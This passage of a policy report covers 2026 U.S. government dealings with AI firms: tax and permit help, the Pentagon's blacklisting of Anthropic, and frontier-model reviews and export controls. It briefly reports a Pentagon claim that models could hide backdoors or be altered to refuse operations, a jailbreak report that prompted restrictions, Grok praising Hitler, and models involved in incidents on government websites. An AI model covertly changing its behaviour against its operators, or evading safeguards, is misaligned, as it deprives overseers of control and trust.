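A tax deduction is less useful to a company without profits, and OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). According to Epoch AI, Oracle was expected to own the hardware at five of the seven Stargate sites, and SoftBank at the other two. The owner claims the deduction, so OpenAI would benefit mainly if its partners passed on some of the savings through lower prices.

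These provisions apply to businesses of every kind, and Republicans favored them long before the AI boom. AI companies gained so much because they were buying so much equipment. The administration was more selective with tariffs. In April 2025 Trump exempted computers, servers and chips from many of his new tariffs, and Axios described technology companies as partly shielded. Without such exemptions, the tariffs would have raised the cost of the data centers he was promoting.

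### Permits and land

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers and the power plants and transmission lines that serve them. It covers projects that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Agencies must look for ways to exempt these projects from full environmental reviews, which can take years. If federal funding covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies should generally presume that the funding doesn't trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act.

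A faster permit can be very valuable, because advanced chips lose value quickly and a developer without enough computing power can't serve all its customers. But the gain is hard to calculate, because that requires knowing how long the permit would have taken under the old rules. Claypool objects that the administration is using the companies' need for power as an excuse to weaken protections against pollution. The administration answers that slow permits would let China build faster.

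States issue many of the most important permits. In November 2026, Texas approved a gas plant for the Stargate site in Shackelford County, with 620 engines and a capacity of almost 2.6 gigawatts (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*). The developer's earlier permit covered less than half of the campus's needs, and Texas had stopped approving such plants for two months. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa said during her campaign that she would pause all data center permits until there were new safeguards, and a president's order could do little to prevent that.

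The federal government has more control over its own land. The July order told the Energy, Interior and Defense departments to offer suitable sites, and the Energy Department chose four in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Such sites often have transmission lines and room for power plants, which can save a developer years. The idea came from Biden, who in his last week in office ordered agencies to lease land for very large AI data centers. He wanted developers to match their electricity use with clean power. Trump revoked that order and allowed gas and coal power.

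### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. The department runs 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of experimental results. The order required the department to combine computers, data and AI models on one platform, which researchers could use to train scientific models and automate experiments.

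According to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), the order lets agencies share federal scientific data with companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI.

An agreement of this kind gives a developer no money by itself, and the order couldn't create a budget for the program because only Congress can. The data could still be valuable to frontier developers, who have already trained on most of the public internet but can't find the unpublished results of thousands of experiments in materials science or nuclear physics there. Government scientists can also tell a company where its models fail on difficult research problems.

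The laboratories also benefit. Under a partnership with AMD that the department announced in October 2025, the government houses new supercomputers, the companies provide the machines and much of the investment, and both share the computing time. The department could get a computer sooner this way than through an ordinary purchase. The value to taxpayers depends on how the partners divide the time and who owns the discoveries, but the public announcements gave little detail on either.

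### Did OpenAI ask for a backstop?

By November 2025 OpenAI had agreed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, many times its revenue. On November 5 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking for ways to finance chips through banks, private equity and perhaps the government. She mentioned a federal "backstop", or guarantee.

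With a federal loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lenders if the borrower can't. Lenders take less risk and charge less interest, so the borrower gains even if the government never pays. If a guarantee lowered the interest rate on $10 billion of debt by two percentage points, the borrower would save $200 million a year, as much as the maximum value of OpenAI's Defense Department award. If the borrower defaulted, taxpayers could lose billions.

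Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote that OpenAI wasn't seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure, and that the word had obscured her point that government and industry both had to help build American capacity. The next day David Sacks wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions.

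Altman also said that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees with the government, but for chip factories that other companies would build. In an October 27 letter, the company had asked the White House to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and electrical equipment. It also recommended grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. These requests don't contradict Altman's denial, which concerned guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers. But OpenAI did want federal help with those data centers, since the tax credit would have cut its costs considerably.

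The administration's position was also less firm than Sacks's statement suggests. In his July order on permits, Trump had told the Commerce Department to set up financial support for large data center projects, with loans and guarantees among the options. Two weeks after the dispute, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years. The loan shows that the government was willing to lend for projects that supply AI companies with power, though it isn't a bailout and Constellation has to repay it.

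### What the government asked in return

Trump has attached political and financial conditions to some of this support. The political condition comes from Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which he signed on the same day as the order on permits. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles: truthfulness, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, as Google's Gemini had done in 2024.

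Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 turned this into contract terms. Vendors must give agencies a way to report biased answers and basic documents about how their models work and how people may use them. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

Supporters say the government, like any buyer, may choose what it buys, and that citizens of all political views pay for these models. Critics answer that an order condemning one side's ideology by name isn't neutral, and that officials could use vague standards to punish a company for answers they dislike. The order could also affect ordinary users, because a developer may find it easier to change a model for everyone than to maintain a separate one for the government. Still, the guidance mostly requires paperwork, and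 companies could comply without retraining their models.

The administration first imposed financial conditions on chipmakers. In August 2025, Trump demanded a share of Nvidia's sales to China, and the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that Intel had won under Biden but hadn't yet received, so support for building factories became a purchase of shares at a below-market price. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China, but he dropped the demand after they met. By June 2026, the government held stakes in about 20 private companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate that Lichtenberg cites.

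On June 5 Trump suggested doing something similar with frontier developers. He told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that this would give the public "a partnership in this revolution". Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials for months. In April OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund that would hold assets linked to AI and could pay citizens directly. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, went further on June 2, when he announced a bill that would make the largest AI companies hand over half their stock.

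Trump said he had already talked to the companies about government equity, but his statement surprised some of the leading ones, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. OpenAI was presumably not surprised. Participation in OpenAI's version would be voluntary, and people in the industry expected companies to donate stakes of 1% to 5% (Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026)). In July OpenAI was considering giving the government a 5% stake and wanted other developers to do the same, but the discussions were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

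A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or 250 times the ceiling of OpenAI's Defense Department award. The company would say it is sharing the gains from AI with the public. Sebastian Mallaby suggested in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that OpenAI may also want to win over the public or the government. A government that owns shares in a developer would lose money by blocking one of its models, so the gift could weaken oversight. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, opposed government ownership for a different reason, warning that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in Chinese-style social control.

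### Did closer ties bring more support?

The 2025 defense awards don't suggest that political ties influenced federal funding. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all received awards with the same ceiling, even though Anthropic had lobbied against the moratorium on state AI laws that spring. xAI won its award while Musk and Trump were publicly feuding (Hürriyet Daily News, *Pentagon awards contracts to xAI, Google and OpenAI*). The same day, xAI announced that every federal agency could now buy its products (Fortune, 2025). HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as openly competed. The simplest explanation is that the Defense Department wanted to try all the leading models it could get.

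OpenAI's failure to get a guarantee is also evidence against a simple exchange of donations for federal money. Greg and Anna Brockman had given MAGA Inc. $25 million less than two months before Sacks ruled out a bailout. But a company with poor relations with the administration might not have been able to discuss chip factory guarantees, a wealth fund and a government stake with senior officials.

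Tax and permit benefits depend on how much a company builds, so its size matters more than its closeness to Trump. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft build the most, and they have also donated to Trump's inauguration or his ballroom. Their tax savings would therefore correlate strongly with their donations even if the donations had no effect.

The better place to look for favoritism is where officials choose between companies, as when they lease federal land, grant access to laboratory data or award contracts without competition. Denford and colleagues found that a significant number of AI contracts were awarded without competition. They thought the likely reason was that agencies believed only one company could do the work, but skipping competition also gives officials more room to help a friend. To test for favoritism, researchers would need to know which companies asked for each lease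 or contract and were turned down, and agencies rarely publish that. Even complete records might not settle the question, because there are only about half a dozen frontier developers to compare.

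## What happens to an AI company that quarrels with the administration?

Anthropic has quarreled with the Trump administration more than any other frontier developer. It lost its Defense Department work, and Trump tried to end its business with every other federal agency. A court blocked most of these penalties, and Anthropic kept growing. Elon Musk attacked Trump much more personally in 2025, but his companies kept their major contracts.

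### Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about his optimism and fear regarding AI. Sacks meant that Anthropic was exaggerating AI's dangers to get rules that start-ups couldn't afford to follow, though critics of the industry usually use "regulatory capture" for companies that escape rules.

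Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic a week later that the company supported a national AI standard, had praised much of Trump's AI Action Plan and agreed with Vice President JD Vance about spreading AI's benefits while limiting its harms. He added that SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had endorsed, exempts smaller companies. The endorsement could still have been self-interested, because Anthropic already published safety policies, and a law requiring them would require less new work from it than from a rival that didn't.

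The Wall Street Journal reported that Sacks also resented that Amodei had gone to the World Economic Forum instead of Trump's inauguration, and that Anthropic had hired officials from Biden's administration. Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024 and called Trump a "feudal warlord". White House officials also resented Anthropic's usage policy, which hindered surveillance work by agencies such as the FBI.

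None of this cost Anthropic its federal contracts in 2025, and in December Amodei toured Washington to repair relations.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance with these limits in place, after vetting it for 18 months.

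In the fall of 2025 the department was preparing GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to chatbots. The department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Amodei objected to surveillance on the grounds that the law hadn't caught up with the technology. Agencies can legally collect or buy a lot of scattered information about Americans, such as where their phones have been, and AI could combine it into detailed profiles of millions of people. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defense but said that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to control them safely.

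The department answered that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. Its demand wasn't aimed only at Anthropic, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials on January 9, 2026, to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Military suppliers don't choose how their equipment is used, but they do state its technical limits, and Amodei presented at least the limit on weapons as a warning of that kind.

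Two smaller disagreements made the dispute worse. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits if officials called to ask permission in real time. Anthropic seems to have meant this as a concession, but Michael took it as a demand for a role in military decisions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, apparently the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

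Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War–era law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for defense. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they treat the same product as both too dangerous to use and essential to defense.

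Two days later Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

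Taken literally, Hegseth's order threatened Anthropic's survival, because Amazon and Google both sell to the military and supply Anthropic with computing power. But the formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 excluded the company only from certain defense work.

Acting on Trump's post, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies cut off Claude within days, and the General Services Administration removed it from the government's shared AI platform. But on the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

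### The legal basis

Hegseth used two laws. Congress passed the older one in 2010 out of fear that foreign enemies would tamper with equipment in a global supply chain. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. He must first consult procurement officials, conclude in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

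The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The government must normally give the company notice and a chance to respond before acting, but it can skip that step when national security is urgently at stake. Companies challenge these decisions directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on March 9, one there and one before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

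The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's red lines. He added that AI models are so opaque that they could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk.

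Anthropic replied that it can't do what Michael described. Once the department installs a Claude model, the model doesn't change, and Anthropic has no access to alter it or shut it down. To change Claude's behavior, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

The government produced no evidence against this and argued instead that Anthropic might build its moral views into a future model and that the tests might miss them. That argument is harder to refute because nobody can fully inspect how a large model works. But the same is true of every developer's models, as the government conceded. The dispute was therefore about whether the department had good reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

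### Two courts, two answers

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Judge Lin, San Francisco | Temporarily blocks Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, but speeds up the case |
| August 27 | Judge Lin | Rules the measures before her illegal and blocks them permanently |
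| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

Lin's March order didn't require the department to use Claude. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it could stop using the product, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the ruling "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors. He also said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. He was partly right, because Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 law.

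The D.C. Circuit left that designation in place in April, during the U.S. war with Iran. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

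In August Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company claiming retaliation has to show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. As evidence of motive, Lin relied on Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic had shown "arrogance" and on the repeated complaints in Michael's memo about the company's public statements. She also noted that nobody in the government had recorded any concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

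The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. It argued that the refusal alone created the risk, and that if officials had wanted to punish Amodei for his public statements, they wouldn't have kept negotiating after he made them. Lin thought the negotiations pointed the other way, because the department can't have believed that Anthropic was a saboteur if Michael thought a deal was very close the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

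Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and that Hegseth had broken the 2010 law. At a hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he wouldn't give a yes or no answer.

A month later the D.C. Circuit reached a different result under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority worried that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. It rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

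The two rulings are partly compatible, because they concern different laws and the appeals court didn't review Trump's government-wide ban or Hegseth's order to contractors, which were the hardest measures to defend. But the judges disagreed about the government's motives, and that disagreement partly followed party lines. Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the appeals court's majority, but the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee.

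Critics of the appeals ruling say it stretches a law about sabotage to cover a disagreement. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law, and that Congress had different threats in mind. The objection seems right about Anthropic's open refusal, since the department can plan around a limit that a supplier has written into a contract. The majority's better argument was about what Anthropic might do quietly after giving in. However, there was no evidence that Anthropic planned this, and a court that accepts the mere possibility would have to accept it for any supplier with strong views.

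Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. It wrote that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would agree, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch.

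Going into December 2026, the Defense Department could still keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. It had already removed Claude, including from the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir provides for analyzing intelligence and choosing targets. Because of Lin's ruling, civilian agencies could use Claude, and defense contractors could do other business with Anthropic.

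### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the department hours after Trump banned Anthropic. It agreed to put its models on the department's classified network for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

OpenAI therefore claimed to have secured the two limits that Anthropic had lost its contracts over, and more. But the contract language that OpenAI published tied the limits to existing laws and department policies. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, wrote that it didn't give OpenAI a free-standing right to forbid a lawful use. If Congress or the department loosened the rules, OpenAI might have no contractual grounds to object. OpenAI said it would also protect the limits by running its models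 only in the cloud, keeping control of its safety systems and involving its own security-cleared staff.

Many people, including some OpenAI employees, thought the company had taken advantage of a rival's punishment, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On March 2 Sam Altman admitted that he had rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He said he had been trying to calm the dispute, and he opposed the designation of Anthropic.

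OpenAI and the department then added wording to the agreement stating that the department wouldn't intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking them with personal data bought from companies. This covered something close to Amodei's main worry about surveillance, but the additions did little about autonomous weapons. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, couldn't use the models without a further change to the contract.

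The department's willingness to add these terms suggests that it objected less to limits on surveillance than to Anthropic's insistence on setting them. It may also have been more flexible because it now needed to replace Claude.

### Musk's quarrel with Trump

Musk fell out with Trump over the tax and spending bill soon after leaving his government job. On June 5, 2025, he claimed that Trump would have lost the election without him and that Trump's name was in the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions of dollars was to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk then threatened to retire SpaceX's Dragon, the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours.

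The administration reviewed SpaceX's contracts, and the Wall Street Journal reported that officials found most of them too important to the Defense Department and NASA to cut. In July 2025 Trump said he wanted Musk's companies to thrive. xAI received a defense award the same month, and in October the Space Force assigned SpaceX five of its seven new national security launches, worth $714 million. Trump and Musk had begun to reconcile in public by then. In January 2026 Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil.

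Musk's companies had setbacks, but none clearly resulted from the quarrel. The General Services Administration dropped a planned deal for Grok after the chatbot praised Hitler in July 2025, and Wired reported that the White House later told the agency to restore it. In October NASA said it would let rivals compete for SpaceX's contract to build a moon lander because the company was behind schedule.

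Personal loyalty to Trump therefore doesn't fully explain who keeps federal contracts. SpaceX was very hard to replace, whereas Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other suppliers. Musk's companies also hadn't refused the military's terms. Still, Musk had helped elect Trump and had been his friend, so he could make up with the president more easily than Amodei could.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

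Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Over a hundred business customers asked it about the dispute, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. 1789 Capital, an investment firm linked to Donald Trump Jr., had already abandoned a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in the company.

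But Anthropic kept growing. Investors valued it at $965 billion by June, and in September its leaked IPO prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). This growth doesn't show that the penalties were harmless, because Lin blocked the worst of them after a month. Anthropic might have lost much of its computing power if Amazon and Google had been forced to choose between it and the military.

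The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company introduced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. News reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had started using it. Relations remained unstable. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's most advanced models in June, but four days after Anthropic lost its appeal in September, Amodei sat with Trump at the White House and signed the accord on AI safety.

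The goodwill lasted less than two weeks. Anthropic told officials on October 8 that its models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites, and it published an account the next evening. Officials were angry that Amodei hadn't mentioned the incidents when he met Trump in September. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official as saying the company was "hiding the ball". Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies as soon as its reviews were complete. It may be reasonable for a company to investigate an incident before reporting it, but officials may also have good reason to want to know about a problem with their own websites before they sign a safety agreement with the company responsible.

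### Punishment or a contract dispute?

The quarrel began as a real dispute over contract terms. Hegseth demanded the same clause from every AI supplier, and Anthropic hadn't lost any contracts over its earlier political disagreements with the administration. The department had a serious reason for not wanting a supplier to decide which lawful operations it could carry out.

The government's response affected Anthropic's business far beyond the disputed contract. The government could have canceled that contract and bought another model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Military needs don't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why military suppliers shouldn't use it for unrelated work. Those measures make sense as punishment, or as threats to make Anthropic accept the terms. The second explanation fits Michael's March 4 email better, because he was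 still trying to make a deal.

It is less clear how much Anthropic's politics mattered. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company in political terms, and Amodei wrote in a leaked internal memo that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it hadn't supported Trump. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, and he later apologized for the memo's tone. OpenAI's president was a major donor to Trump's super PAC, but OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic refused, so its better treatment doesn't show that the donation helped. The best test would be a Trump-friendly company refusing the same terms, but no such frontier developer has publicly done so.

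The punishment may have made such a refusal less likely. Trade groups for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning. Even so, technology associations, employees of OpenAI and Google, and former military leaders filed briefs supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. The docket lists only one outside brief for the government, from a fellow at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute.

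## How has the administration handled the risks of the most advanced models?

The Trump administration has never written binding safety rules for frontier models, which supports the claim by critics in both parties that Trump's ties to AI companies have made it unwilling to regulate them. But it has also intervened more forcefully than any earlier administration. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and officials then decided when OpenAI could fully release one of its own.

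### The order of June 2, 2026

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April gave the government a new security problem, because the model's ability to find software flaws could help hackers as well as defenders. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, traces the June order to that announcement.

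Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he didn't like "certain aspects" of it. His former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly just called him, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). He worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (PBS, 2026).

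The version Trump signed 12 days later was only a little weaker. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences in the part about reviewing models. The signed version gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, and it added the commerce secretary to the officials who had to be consulted. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. The calls may have shortened the review, but they didn't eliminate it.

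The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a review process, which works roughly as follows.

1. The government develops a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
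3. If it is, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies.

The 30-day period in Trump's order comes before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports often described it as a 30-day review before public release. The order's threshold depends only on a model's cyber abilities. It has no equivalent to the special reporting threshold in Biden's order for models trained on biological data.

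The process is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. That may have been a smaller concession to the industry than it seems. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped him.

Supporters saw the order as a modest step. The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute described it as formalizing what companies already did, such as OpenAI's program that gave trusted cyber defenders early access to its models.

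### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power instead. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful Mythos 5. The department told the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

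Export controls can apply inside the United States because the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. The directive therefore covered even Anthropic employees who weren't citizens, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available. The Associated Press (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

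The government cited national security but didn't publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The immediate cause was apparently a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. As a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which reported Amazon's role, called the decision "entirely arbitrary". The government hadn't used a formal test or an agreed threshold, and it acted after customers had started using Fable. The article also said the government's bad relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

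Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law and "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to let foreigners use the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was available again the next day.

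### OpenAI's limited release

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed the government its plans and what the models could do. At the government's request, it released the models on June 26 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the models to everyone that day. The company said it didn't think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). The administration approved a broad release on July 8.

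| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | After Fable's public release | Before public release |
| What it used | A legal directive | A request |
| Who could use the models | Nobody outside Anthropic | A small group of partners |
| How long the limits lasted | 18 days | 12 days |

OpenAI's gentler treatment has a simpler explanation than its president being one of the largest donors to Trump's super PAC. GPT-5.6 wasn't public yet, so officials could make a request, and OpenAI had good reason to agree after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The donation also didn't get OpenAI the launch it wanted.

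### The argument that this is licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". He had made the argument more fully in an August article for the Center for American Progress.

Conner argues that the administration now acts as a licensing authority for frontier models, deciding what standards they must meet, when companies may release them, and who gets early access. Conner concludes that the system is "voluntary" in name only. The order set up a voluntary review, but other developers saw from the controls on Anthropic what the government could do to a company that released a model without its approval. OpenAI then agreed to a request it disliked and waited for approval.

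Conner accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos, and he doesn't claim that the restriction was wrong. But he worries that no public rules stop officials from abusing this power. In his hypothetical examples, officials could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested, or make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

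He wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure and court review. This is close to what Anthropic asked for in June.

The weak point in his argument is that no company has openly defied the government. OpenAI complied, so nobody knows whether the government would have blocked GPT-5.6 if the company had refused. But a company that expects punishment can be influenced by a threat without testing it, and export controls can take effect the day a company receives the letter.

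Some people who usually oppose regulation share Conner's view. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that Trump's team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. RANE warned that the June restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese competitors sell models abroad. Other critics think the administration regulates too little. Both complaints are possible because the administration has published no rules to compare its actions with.

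### What the government won't disclose

Officials finished the framework for reviewing models around August 1, 2026. On August 4 they went through it with a few companies and said they wouldn't publish it, although Semafor reported that they planned a public event to promote it. The June order classifies the test and the threshold but not the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so the order didn't require the administration to keep the framework secret.

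Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports leaked details of the administration's framework for reviewing advanced models. The framework exempts open models and covers closed ones that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During a review, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models instead of early ones. This makes the test results more relevant to the public, but gives the government no say over how a company uses a powerful model internally in the months before it submits the model.

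In his Lawfare article, Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, which has its own institute for testing frontier models.

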